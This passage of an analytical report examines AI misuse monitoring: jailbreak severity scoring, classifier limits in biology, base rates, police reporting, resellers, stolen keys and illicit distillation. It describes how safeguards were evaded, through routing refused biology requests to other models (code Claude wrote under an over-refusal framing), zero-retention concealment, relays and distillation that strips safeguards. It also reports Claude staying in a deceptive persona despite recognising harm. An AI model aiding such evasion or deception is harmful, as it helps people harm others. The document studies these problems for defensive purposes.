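3. **Ease of weaponisation**: how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. **Discoverability**: how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that works on the first attempt, enables many kinds of attack and can be found online by anyone would score high on the last three criteria, but it would score low on the first if a free model gave the same help. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks.

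By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on capability gain because every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The government still thought the report serious enough to restrict the model. An agreed scale could have shown both sides what they disagreed about, but it would not have settled the matter, because the June outline has no rule for combining the four scores and does not specify who assigns them. Under the first criterion, the same jailbreak also becomes less severe as freely available models improve, even though an attacker can do as much harm with it as before.

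### When the same text serves a therapy or a weapon

Providers have the most difficulty telling legitimate uses from harmful ones in biology. Anthropic gives the example of botulinum toxin, which several states pursued as a weapon and which doctors now use in tiny amounts to treat migraine and muscle spasms. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, has been tested in trials as a treatment for cancer pain. Both toxins act powerfully on nerves, which makes them useful as well as dangerous. Whether they treat or poison someone depends on the dose, how it is delivered and who uses it, and a scientist can ask about the molecule without mentioning any of these.

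If a drug developer and a weapons developer send identical text, a system that receives only that text must block both requests or answer both, however good its classifier is.

In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan work on how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals. Such research can help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also help someone create one. The researcher was affiliated with a credible institution and probably had physical samples of the virus, but used a US server to hide their location because Anthropic doesn't serve the region. They exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

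All of them went through Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. The company attributes this to classifiers on its stronger models, which block this kind of research. It judged that the help was mainly clerical, with some study design and data analysis, and much less than a stronger model would have given. Blocking was a real but partial success. The classifiers detected the subject and limited the help, but they did not determine the researcher's intent, and they would presumably have stopped a vaccine scientist with the same questions. The estimate of how much the models helped is also Anthropic's own.

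Classifiers did much less in two projects on toxins. In one, a researcher used Claude to assemble an atlas of venom peptides (short protein fragments) from several groups of animals, and then to build a system that generates optimised versions of them. The stated aim was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. In the other, a researcher redesigned various toxins by computer for a national research programme and mostly described the goals as therapeutic. That researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to be vague about the identity of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins.

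Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through by design. The company built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were specialists working on new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions. A researcher in a supported country could have asked the same questions without breaking those rules.

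Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It concludes that a classifier cannot prevent harm in such fields while still allowing the benefits, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Filters would still restrict the most dangerous content. For the rest, the provider would check the account and the institution behind it, and keep enough data to detect misuse later.

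This moves the difficulty to a point where the provider can at least collect more evidence. It would work well against a novice with no laboratory or employer, but less well in the cases Anthropic describes, where working scientists had institutions or state programmes behind them and might have passed an ordinary credential check. The provider would have to judge the institution and perhaps the state as well. Even honest applicants may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

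## What usage monitoring can and cannot observe

A classifier usually has to judge a request within moments, based on little more than the conversation. Usage monitoring gives the provider more time and more context, such as what the same customer asked last week, which card was used to pay for the account and whether other accounts behave the same way. As a result, software and sometimes people review the conversations of many customers who have broken no rule.

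### What a provider can see

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content of requests and answers | The subject, the text or code produced, and often the user's own description of the project | Whether the description is true |
| Account and payment data | A name, an email address, a phone number, a card | Whether they belong to the person typing |
| Network origin | A rough location, or the use of a known relay | Where a user behind a relay really is |
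| Timing and volume | Automation, working hours, sudden bursts | Whether the automation serves a business or a scam |
| Links between accounts | Shared cards, servers, templates or instructions | Other accounts of the same user that share none of these |

Users often reveal their identity or activities in what they type. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes staff of Iranian propaganda bodies who hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the same user also had it edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes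 users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2025 that an Iranian hacking group had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key.

These users all gave the model their paperwork or working code. Someone who asks only narrow technical questions leaves monitors much less evidence, so published cases probably overrepresent careless and bureaucratic offenders.

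Links between accounts help most when an operation tries to look like many unrelated people. Anthropic traced about 70 news sites, which posed as independent local newsrooms on several continents, to one account and a French advertising agency. In another case, it found nine accounts belonging to a Russian freelance team. The team had used one account to write software for a swarm of attack drones and the other eight only for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who saw just those eight would have had no reason to object.

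### What stays out of sight

Providers often cannot observe a user's intent. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic knew the subject and the institution, but Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

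A provider also sees little of what happens outside the conversation. Anthropic says that it can watch an influence operation being built but can't follow it once the posts go out, and then depends on researchers and other companies. Sometimes users reveal what happened. After a group of engineers in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, Anthropic could infer that the test had failed because they returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

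Providers also cannot see work done on other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some offenders use different models at different stages, so each provider holds only part of the record. Google's November 2025 report describes an extreme case in which malware used by Russian military hackers queried an open-weight Chinese model hosted by another company, so the makers of closed models had no traffic to monitor. Even within a single service, a task split into harmless-looking parts can escape review.

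Finally, a provider may have agreed not to keep the content. Under zero data retention, it can still screen a request as it passes, because the model has to process the request to answer it, but nobody can reread the request if suspicion arises later. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this arrangement, but it also appeals to people who want to conceal what they are doing. When Anthropic followed up the chikungunya request, it found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available and used a zero-retention service to hide what they asked. The developers had also used Claude through accounts outside that service, where they discussed their customers and the safety classifiers that annoyed them. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude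 through partners with zero data retention.

### Checks during use and review afterwards

Monitoring during use can stop harm before it happens, but it has to be fast and cheap enough to run on all traffic. Later review can take days and draw on months of records, but the user may already have what they wanted by then. Providers combine the two by using software to select conversations for human review. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, an automated system at OpenAI flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and a human reviewer reads them and can report an imminent threat to the police.

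Reviewing usage afterwards also improves the checks made during use. In 2025 Anthropic investigated a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. After banning the accounts, the company started building a classifier to detect this kind of activity in future, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

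Both methods look for misuse that someone has already thought of. Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, to find unfamiliar patterns without having staff read private chats. An AI model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a title and short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small and arranges the rest in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. An analyst might learn that several thousand conversations concern marketing copy without reading any of them.

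Clio's grouping of conversations revealed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke Anthropic's rules, even though no individual conversation did. Clio is a poor tool for finding a lone attacker, because it discards small groups to protect privacy and so also discards rare kinds of misuse. To ban anyone, staff have to trace a group back to particular accounts, and those users then lose the privacy that the summary gave them.

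### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has one million accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, but most of its flags are wrong because innocent accounts outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one.

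If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose about 100 innocent customers for each malicious one. Having people review each flagged account for 20 minutes would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years for one full-time employee.

A second signal can make the job manageable. Suppose that half of the malicious accounts, but only one innocent account in 200, share a payment card or a device with an account that the provider has already banned. If this signal is independent of the first, about 50 malicious and 50 innocent accounts show both, and one person can read those 100 files in a week. Requiring both signals misses the other half of the malicious accounts, including those of anyone careful enough to use a new card and device.

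Human investigators can also use evidence that the detector never had. They can check whether a company exists, ask another provider what it has seen, or notice that a user whose activity looks alarming is a contracted security tester. Once they confirm one case, they can look for accounts linked to it. An account that shares a server and a set of instructions with a known spyware developer is far more likely to be malicious than an account picked at random.

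Real searches run into the same problem. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Some had notable potential for harm, but most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had narrowed the search to institutions it already had reason to watch. A rule that treated the institution alone as proof of misuse would mostly have punished ordinary scientists.

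### What monitoring has found

A provider can learn a lot about an attack when its model does the work, as it did for an espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage operation. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. It used AI to set up phishing sites, run commands inside victims' networks and sort stolen mail. Other AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions.

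Anthropic could therefore reconstruct the operation in detail, including its targets and tools. But the group had already used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and in one intrusion it took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Outsiders saw other parts of the operation. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of how the group hijacked hotel Wi-Fi. Defenders could use that account regardless of which AI model the attackers chose next.

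The provider learned much less from individual exchanges in a network of more than 20 dating apps. A Chinese studio advertised the profiles as all human, but about three in four were Claude personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages when they used up their quota. The studio hired people for the video calls that Claude could not make, and used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies.

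The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, which is a permitted product. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. The evidence was in the number of personas, the accounts behind them, the developers' documents and the apps themselves, some of which hid features from app-store reviewers. In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Checking that reasoning might have raised an alarm earlier than checking the messages.

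### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether misuse is becoming more serious. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure this using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected them from a larger group of banned accounts because their records were detailed enough to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations.

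Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The score adds these components instead of multiplying them, because multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. It measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

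The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score. What the account used the model for was a better sign of danger. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to write malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and those 54 scored about ten points above the average.

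The rise could come from better detection rather than more dangerous attackers. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 malicious accounts are active in each half-year, and 500 of them deserve a medium or high risk rating. In the first half, the provider catches 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so the riskier share is 33%. In the second half, better tools help it catch 250 riskier accounts and the same number of low-risk ones, so the share rises to 56% even though the attackers have not changed.

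Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also note that users asked for more help finding accounts inside compromised networks (up 8.9%) and less help with phishing (down 8.6%). This makes a real change more likely, but better detection of activity inside networks would produce the same shift. The safest reading is that Anthropic is finding more accounts that use Claude in the later stages of an attack.

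### The cases nobody counts

These figures leave out misuse that a provider fails to detect, and the provider also chooses which detected cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted just over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. Such reports cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. They also cannot show whether one company's service attracts more of it than another's, because a provider that investigates thoroughly will look worse than one that does not.

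Outside tips reveal some of the misuse that monitoring misses. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report from other organizations. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner pointed it to an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a tip about Kenya. In 2025, Anthropic also used public reporting and shared intelligence to find many accounts used by North Korean workers with fraudulent remote jobs.

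A provider could use such tips to estimate its detection rate. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the provider had already caught 5 of them, it could estimate that it catches about a quarter. The estimate would be rough, because outsiders mostly notice operations that leave public traces, such as fake news sites, and rarely notice a spy who works quietly. Providers could also plant realistic test accounts and publish how many their staff found. Either figure would be a better measure of whether monitoring works than the total number of banned accounts.

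### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a provider that monitors use has to process those conversations too. In the base-rate example, reviewers would read the chats of 9,999 innocent people to find 99 offenders. Others can also get whatever the provider stores, either by compelling the provider to hand it over or by stealing it. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the second half of 2025 and handed over data in 62 cases, and it received 146 requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The number of requests nearly doubled between the two periods, though it is still small for such a large service.

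Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, warned against letting AI companies become a private surveillance wing of the police. The danger depends partly on the government, because a conversation that helps police in one country prevent an attack could help police in another find a dissident.

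One reply is that monitoring also protects people who never agreed to any terms of use. Anthropic banned 16 accounts used by two Iranian security units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Those people were not Anthropic's customers, so privacy rules that covered only customers would have protected the units' requests but not their victims.

Another reply is that providers can limit the intrusion by having software do the first reading, deleting records quickly, restricting which employees may open a conversation, and keeping more data only where a model could do more harm. Anthropic roughly does the last of these: by default, it stores ordinary API conversations only for its Fable and Mythos models. But apart from one case of copying, every case in the September report involved Anthropic's weaker models. A provider that deletes ordinary traffic from its weaker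 models depends on the first automated check to flag what is worth keeping.

Privacy and detection conflict here, and no summary tool removes the conflict. Short retention with narrow exceptions seems a reasonable compromise for most customers. Zero retention is harder to defend for a customer that resells access to people the provider cannot identify, because the provider then doesn't know who is asking or what they asked.

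### When to warn the police

A ban ends a customer's access but does not stop a person who intends to hurt someone in person. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two people at home and six at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

An automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police. It said the activity did not meet its test at the time, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account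 banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had published the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

Lawsuits by victims claim that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that its public relations leaders overruled them. OpenAI calls this false and denies that public relations played any part, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the authorities. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has yet tested the claims, and the province relies on a duty to warn that no court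 has ever applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI held the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed but did not require it to tell the authorities. If so, OpenAI had enough information to make a report, and the question was whether it should.

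OpenAI argues for a high reporting threshold because unannounced police visits can distress the account holder and reports raise privacy concerns. Many people write violent fiction, vent their anger or describe thoughts they will never act on. Some who need help may stop talking about it if they expect to be reported. A report also might not have prevented this attack. According to The Straits Times, the police already knew of the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home, then later returned them.

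Tracy Vaillancourt, a professor at the University of Ottawa who studies youth violence, called the decision a missed opportunity, though she acknowledged the privacy problem. The police could have combined OpenAI's information with their own and might have looked again at the guns.

The weakest part of OpenAI's test was that it required a threat to be imminent as well as credible. A plan for an attack months away is not imminent, however serious it is. Banning the user makes matters worse in one respect, because the provider stops observing them and nobody else starts. When a provider closes an account over apparent planning of violence, it should decide at the same time whether to report the case. If trained reviewers find a credible threat to identifiable people or a particular place, the lack of a date is a poor reason not to report it. Vague anger or obvious fiction should still not be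 enough for a report.

Providers already report some content in bulk. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. US law requires these reports, and the material is illegal whatever the user intended. Threats of violence take far more judgement to assess, so requiring providers to report every mention of violence would overwhelm the police with false alarms.

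After the shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government stronger rules on contacting the police, a direct contact for Canadian officers and better detection of banned users who return. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Regular reports are due from early 2027. To judge the new threshold, readers would need to know how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many sent them to someone harmless, and how many attackers OpenAI had flagged but not reported.

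## Identifying customers: resellers, stolen keys and copied models

After OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, the attacker opened another. A ban applies to an account, so it works only if the provider can connect that account to a person or organisation and recognise them when they return. A lone user may get around a ban with a new email address, and larger users can buy access from resellers whose business is evading bans.

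### Accounts that hide their users

At best, an account shows who registered it. The name may be invented and the payment card stolen. If a thief is using a genuine customer's API key, the name, company and payment history are all real, and the customer gets the bill. Keys are easy to steal because developers sometimes leave them in code that other people can read. Anthropic describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys.

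Resellers also stand between the provider and the user. Some, such as the large cloud companies, sell access with the provider's permission. Others sell it without permission to people in countries where the provider does not do business. They open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and send their customers' requests through them. If the provider bans one account, the reseller switches to another, and the customer notices at most a short interruption.

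Sometimes the user does not know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could close the accounts Moonshot was using, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, but it could not ban the user, who had no account with Anthropic.

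### Three cases from Anthropic's report

Anthropic banned the life-sciences platform from the chikungunya case, worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised its location, and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform was back within days of the ban, and within weeks its developers were working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The developers also changed their product so that requests about biology went to other companies' more permissive models. Before release, they ran a test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic's classifiers moved the most sensitive requests off Claude, but the scientists kept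 their service and got answers from another model. Few of these blocks therefore ended an attempt, in terms of the simple model of prevention described earlier.

In a second case, Anthropic investigated an account with a randomly generated email address and found that it was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to relays shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. One customer spent about an hour with Claude Opus 5 drafting a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, for a state-associated laboratory. The classifiers did not block this work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

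A shared account undermines usage monitoring because its history mixes the requests of a dozen strangers. A grant writer with a worrying project might look harmless among the other users, and an innocent customer would lose access if another user did something forbidden.

The third case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands payment for not publishing it. They stole AI keys during their intrusions and used one for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. One affiliate also used the key to develop a shop for stolen card data that posed as a French police site. An identity check at registration would not have helped, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer. Detecting the misuse required noticing that the key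 was being used differently.

### Why copying a model matters to misuse

Most users of resold accounts just want answers, but some are AI developers collecting answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Distillation is normal when a developer uses its own model as the teacher or has permission to use another company's. Anthropic calls it illicit when a developer does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

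Distillation matters to misuse as well as to the provider's business, because a developer can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The classifiers, account checks and bans that Anthropic applies to Claude do not cover a model distilled from it, which refuses only what its own developer trains it to refuse. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that this raises the risk of misuse. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI gave a congressional committee the same warning in February 2026, with biology and chemistry as its examples.

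Blocking dangerous subjects may not be enough to prevent this. In its own research, Anthropic found that training on a frontier model's answers can help another model develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the answers barely touch on those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which a model uses for nearly every task. The finding is plausible, but the report gives no figures for the size of the effect.

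Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Once such a system is trained, its users no longer need the American provider, so closing their accounts does not affect it.

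### The campaigns Anthropic reports

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. In its September report, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals and assume that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran through all of May, June and July.

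| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
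| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek collected exchanges more than three times as fast. The totals also include different kinds of work. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models.

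The volume per account varied even more. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account, which should stand out unless many ordinary customers run automated software. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, it sent almost 300,000 in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account, about what a casual user might send. A quota on each account, the defence Shevlane suggested in 2022, would hardly affect a campaign with so few requests per account.

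Some developers can get a model's outputs without an account with its provider. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts of conversations that intermediaries had recorded and sold. Anthropic found that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' conversations.

### Denials and corroboration

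DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about similar US government accusations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones.

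The ministry is right about the technique, but its argument does not address the false identities and stolen cards. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

Several other organisations have reported similar activity. OpenAI has linked accounts to DeepSeek employees, and part of a later operation to people associated with Moonshot. Google reported an operation that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused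 Chinese companies of having copied American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse, and the US government is trying to hold back China's AI industry, so evidence from Chinese documents is useful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found that Chinese industry widely trains models on the answers of American models and that Beijing encourages distillation. The records make the general accusation hard to dismiss, but they do not confirm Anthropic's totals or its attribution of particular campaigns, which rest on data that only Anthropic holds.

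### How much of China's progress comes from copying

A large number of copied exchanges does not show how much a model gained from them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. Anthropic also found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

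In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, distinguishes between two stages of training. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. Post-training improves its performance on particular tasks, and distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, helps mainly at this stage. Chan therefore expects measures against distillation to affect updates between major releases, while limits on computing power would do more to hold back the next flagship models. On this view, distillation explains part of the quality of Chinese models but not how their developers built the underlying systems. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

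Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at stopping it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Some evidence supports this. A person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly why its GLM-5.5 model was late, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay suggests that Zhipu was getting some benefit from distillation. But this account comes from one anonymous source, and Zhipu meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three times its size because of a new design.

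Copying that contributes little to a model's overall progress could still be a serious misuse problem, because it could give the model one dangerous skill without making it a general rival to Claude. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's best model, Fable. It gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to another American company's best model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu's staff chose these models specifically because they thought their safeguards were weaker, so protecting Fable did not stop Zhipu from seeking the same ability elsewhere.

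### Identity checks and the example of banks

Anthropic can require identity documents when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that do not comply. But in June 2026, the company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, and a reseller can pay real people to pass a check and then use their accounts.

Many proposals for stricter checks take banks as their model. Banks must verify who their customers are, find out who ultimately owns the companies they serve, watch for transactions that do not fit a customer's business, and report suspicious ones. These rules apply to every licensed bank, so a customer rejected by one cannot switch to another that skips the checks. AI providers mostly set their own rules, so a strict provider may lose customers to a lax one. Providers also have no equivalent of a bank's power to freeze money it still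 holds, because they cannot take back an answer they have already given.

The banking rules have costs that AI providers would probably share:

- **Exclusion.** People without recognised documents have trouble opening accounts, and banks sometimes drop whole groups of lawful customers, such as money-transfer firms or charities in war zones, because checking them costs more than they bring in. An AI provider could similarly turn away a student whose passport its software cannot read, or a Chinese citizen working lawfully in London.
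- **Privacy.** A bank's files link a name to payments. An AI provider's files could link a passport to questions about illness, sexuality or politics, and a thief or a government that obtained them would get both.
- **Delay.** Checking one person may take minutes, but tracing the owners of a company with several layers of subsidiaries can take weeks. Small software firms are used to getting an API key the same day.

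A provider can lose fewer honest customers by checking only suspicious accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has one million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to resellers. A document check catches 80% of the resellers' accounts, and 3% of honest customers fail it or refuse to take it. If the provider checks everyone, it catches 4,000 resellers' accounts and loses about 29,850 honest customers. Now suppose it checks only the accounts that its monitoring flags, which include 90% of the resellers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It then catches 3,600 resellers' accounts, a tenth fewer, and loses about 300 honest customers, 99% fewer.

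For ordinary models, checking only suspicious users therefore seems much better than checking everyone. But for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, it makes sense to check every user before granting access, as the trusted access programmes do, because missing a single account could matter more than losing many customers. Providers should also require resellers to identify their own users, since a provider that verifies only the reseller still doesn't know who is using its model. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 takes a similar approach to computing power, with officials expecting chip exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers.

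### Tracing networks and sharing findings

If the accounts in a network are interchangeable, banning them one at a time does little to stop the network. Anthropic therefore tries to work out which organisation is behind it. For its February report, Anthropic matched data attached to requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced other accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Knowing the organisation lets the provider act against all the accounts it can find and watch for replacements.

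Even then, the organisation may have other accounts ready. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several developers were using the same resellers. Closing one large reseller could disrupt all of these developers, and may achieve more than pursuing each one separately.

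Sharing findings with other providers should help when a banned customer moves to a competitor, as Moonshot reportedly did. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes the move as a response to being shut out by OpenAI and Anthropic. If all four companies recognised the same network, Moonshot would have fewer strong models to copy. Providers already exchange some warnings, but if they shared more, one provider's mistaken suspicion could lock an innocent customer out of every major service, without the customer knowing which company made the mistake. Providers should therefore include the evidence when they share a warning, make their own checks when they receive one, and allow customers to appeal.

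### Laws and sanctions

Using false identities and stolen cards, as these campaigns did, can already be a crime, but distillation itself is not illegal. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, wants the government to treat model extraction as industrial espionage. It concedes that existing law "does not always reach cleanly" some of the conduct it calls theft.

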